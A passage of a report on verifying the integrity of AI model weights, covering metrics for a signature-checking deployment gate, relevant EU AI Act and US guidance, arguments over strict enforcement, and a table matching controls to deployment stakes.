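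### Four measures for a running gate

The figures below describe an invented company with 200 running model deployments.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight coverage | deployments whose weights the gate covers, divided by all running deployments | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Wrongful refusals | good artifacts refused, divided by good artifacts submitted | 8 of 400 in a month, or 2% |
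| Time added | time from submission to decision, with machine checks and human review listed separately | 40 seconds for the checks, two days in quarantine |
| Exceptions | number granted, number still open and number past their expiry date | 14 granted, 5 open, 2 expired |

A deployment's weights are covered if a check ties the exact bytes the server loads to a signature the policy accepts. The company has signed images in 171 of its 200 deployments and might report 85.5% coverage. But in 51 of those 171, the container fetches its weights after it starts, and nothing checks them. Only 120 deployments have covered weights, so the correct figure is 60%.

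The total of 200 has to come from the cluster's own list of running pods. If the company counted only the deployments in the gate's log, it would leave out any that had bypassed the gate, and coverage would look better than it is.

Tan and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of steps in their attack scenarios at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. This is a useful measure of the rule's breadth, but a policy can fire without stopping the artifact, and a gate whose policies always fired would score 100%. The measure also doesn't show how many deployments the gate protects. An assessor who sees a coverage figure should ask which of the two it is.

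If the gate wrongly refuses 2% of 400 clean artifacts in a month and correctly stops two bad ones, eight of its ten refusals are mistakes, and engineers will soon assume that every refusal is wrong. Tan and colleagues plan to measure false positives on a curated set of clean artifacts. This will probably underestimate the rate, because everyday artifacts have messier records. The company should therefore also count the refusals that reviewers overturn.

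They also plan to time hashing, scanning and signature checks separately, and to measure how many artifacts the gate can process in parallel. Human review matters more in the example, because two days in quarantine is over 4,000 times as long as 40 seconds of checking. Another of their measures, the share of quarantine records with usable advice on what to fix, may predict that delay. An engineer can act at once on "restore the record from the store" but has to ask somebody how to fix a "policy violation".

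A company can lower its refusal rate by granting more exceptions, so it should report the two numbers together. The two expired exceptions in the example need attention first, because someone either forgot them or built a service that depends on them. Each exception should have a named owner. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies of AI governance acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer describe how to assign responsibility for it.

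### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A support chatbot built on Q probably isn't high-risk, but a system that used Q to screen job applicants probably would be. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 changed when the requirements take effect. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

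| Provision | What it requires | What the firm's pipeline can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | technical documentation | lineage of Q, origin of D, test reports |
| Article 12 | automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | little, because these logs come from the running service |
| Article 15 | resilience against unauthorised alteration, and measures against poisoning where appropriate | signatures, checks at loading, recall of bad datasets |
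| Article 25 | a written agreement with suppliers on information and technical access | a list of records that the contractor must deliver |

None of these four provisions requires anyone to sign a model. The European Commission's *Annex IV* comes closest, requiring test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An evaluation service's automatic signature probably wouldn't satisfy that, so a person at the firm should sign the report too. The annex also requires a description of any third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider modified them. The firm could write that description by hand, but its provenance records would let an auditor check it.

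The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging of what the system does in use, so a firm with perfect provenance for Q could still break this rule if its service kept no logs.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires cybersecurity solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it leaves the choice of method open. Signing is one reasonable way to detect an altered model, and the firm can combine it with others. The JRC (2023), the Commission's research centre, wrote that a system might comply with the draft Act through measures outside the model, but warned that this wouldn't always be possible.

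Article 25 may be the most useful provision for a firm that wants records from its suppliers. It exempts most free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose AI models, so the publisher of an open model like B can't assume it is exempt. Since the July amendment, breaches of this duty can also be fined.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law that sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. If the firm sells Q inside such a product, it has to check that law too, even though these AI Act provisions don't require signing.

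Current guidance in the United States is also mainly about documentation. Lawyers at Foley, writing on Mondaq, cite voluntary bill-of-materials guidance from CISA and its G7 partners, and a classification of attacks on machine learning from the standards agency NIST. They advise manufacturers to turn such guidance into contract terms. A supplier would have to update its records after each retraining, vouch for their accuracy and pass the same duties on to its own suppliers. If it can't disclose something, it could place it in escrow or let a third party review it. The recommended terms cover controls against tampering but don't specify signatures.

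An assessor should therefore judge separately whether the firm has the documents that the law requires and whether it can prove that nobody altered the model, because either can be true without the other.

### The case for strict enforcement, and the case against

HiddenLayer compares running unverified models with running unsigned software in production, which established security practice already forbids. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison is fair. NVIDIA argues in the Coalition for Secure AI's paper that the danger grows as models begin to act on other systems, because one tampered model could then steal data or misuse its access. It also reports that adding signatures to its publishing process was "seamless", but NVIDIA is a large company signing models in a catalogue it controls, so its experience doesn't show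 that refusing other people's unsigned models is equally easy.

Most of the objections come from people who favour signing. Tan and colleagues describe a trade-off between strictness and availability, and the Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges tension between security, integration effort, speed and ease of use. Machine checks add little delay for a model the size of Q. Delay from human review is a stronger objection, and the company in the example would have to fix its two-day quarantine before making the rule stricter.

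The coalition also warns about lock-in to one vendor. Its example is AWS Signer, which works well with Amazon's other services but ties the user to them. The coalition suggests software that translates between signature formats. This avoids the lock-in but gives the firm another component to maintain and protect. An open format such as OMS reduces the problem because any program that follows the specification can check the signature.

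Small publishers bear a larger share of the burden. EU lawmakers accepted this argument for documentation, and the July amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form that assessors must accept. A strict gate has no such allowance, so a researcher who publishes a good model without signing it loses users. If the hub signed models, as in Google's Kaggle prototype, that would ease the burden.

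Better tools are least likely to remove the objection that signing creates false confidence. SC Media's commentary on npm raised this objection about software packages. The lawyers on Mondaq make a similar point about suppliers, whose own attestations they say may not be enough for high-stakes litigation, a regulator's examination or a forensic investigation. The Coalition for Secure AI encourages false confidence when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can show that a producer released a faulty model as clearly as it can show that someone else altered a good one.

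These objections are good reasons to fit the controls to the stakes, but they are weak reasons to leave signatures unchecked.

### Matching the controls to the stakes

CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, from the same coalition, advises organisations to choose among its three maturity levels according to their risk profile. One possible division for the firm is this:

| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
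|---|---|---|---|
| Example | a tool that drafts internal text | Q answering customers | a model that issues refunds by itself or screens job applicants |
| Required records | approved digest, safe file format | full chain from I to D and B | full chain, plus independent evidence of any training done by a contractor |
| Where to check | at download | promotion, admission and the first load | promotion, admission and every load |
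| If evidence is missing | log it and set a date to fix it | quarantine | block |
| Exceptions | the team's manager approves | the security team approves, for 24 hours | two people approve, and only if no fallback works |
| Refusal tests | after each update of the checking software | daily, and after each policy change | the same, plus attempts by outside testers to get past the gate |

The independent evidence could be a hardware report from a cloud provider's machine or a repeat of the training run on the firm's own GPUs.

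The safe file format and a block on outgoing connections belong in every column, because malware in a drafting tool can steal passwords as easily as malware in a refund system. The stakes therefore depend on the machine as well as on the model's job. For example, a drafting tool belongs in the high-stakes column if it runs on a laptop that holds a signing key.

With this division, the assessor can judge the 60% coverage in the example. Suppose that of the 80 deployments with uncovered weights, 70 are drafting tools, nine answer customers and one issues refunds. The drafting tools can stay as they are if someone checked their weights at download. The nine that answer customers need a deadline for covering their weights. The refund service should require human approval to act until its server checks the weights at every load.
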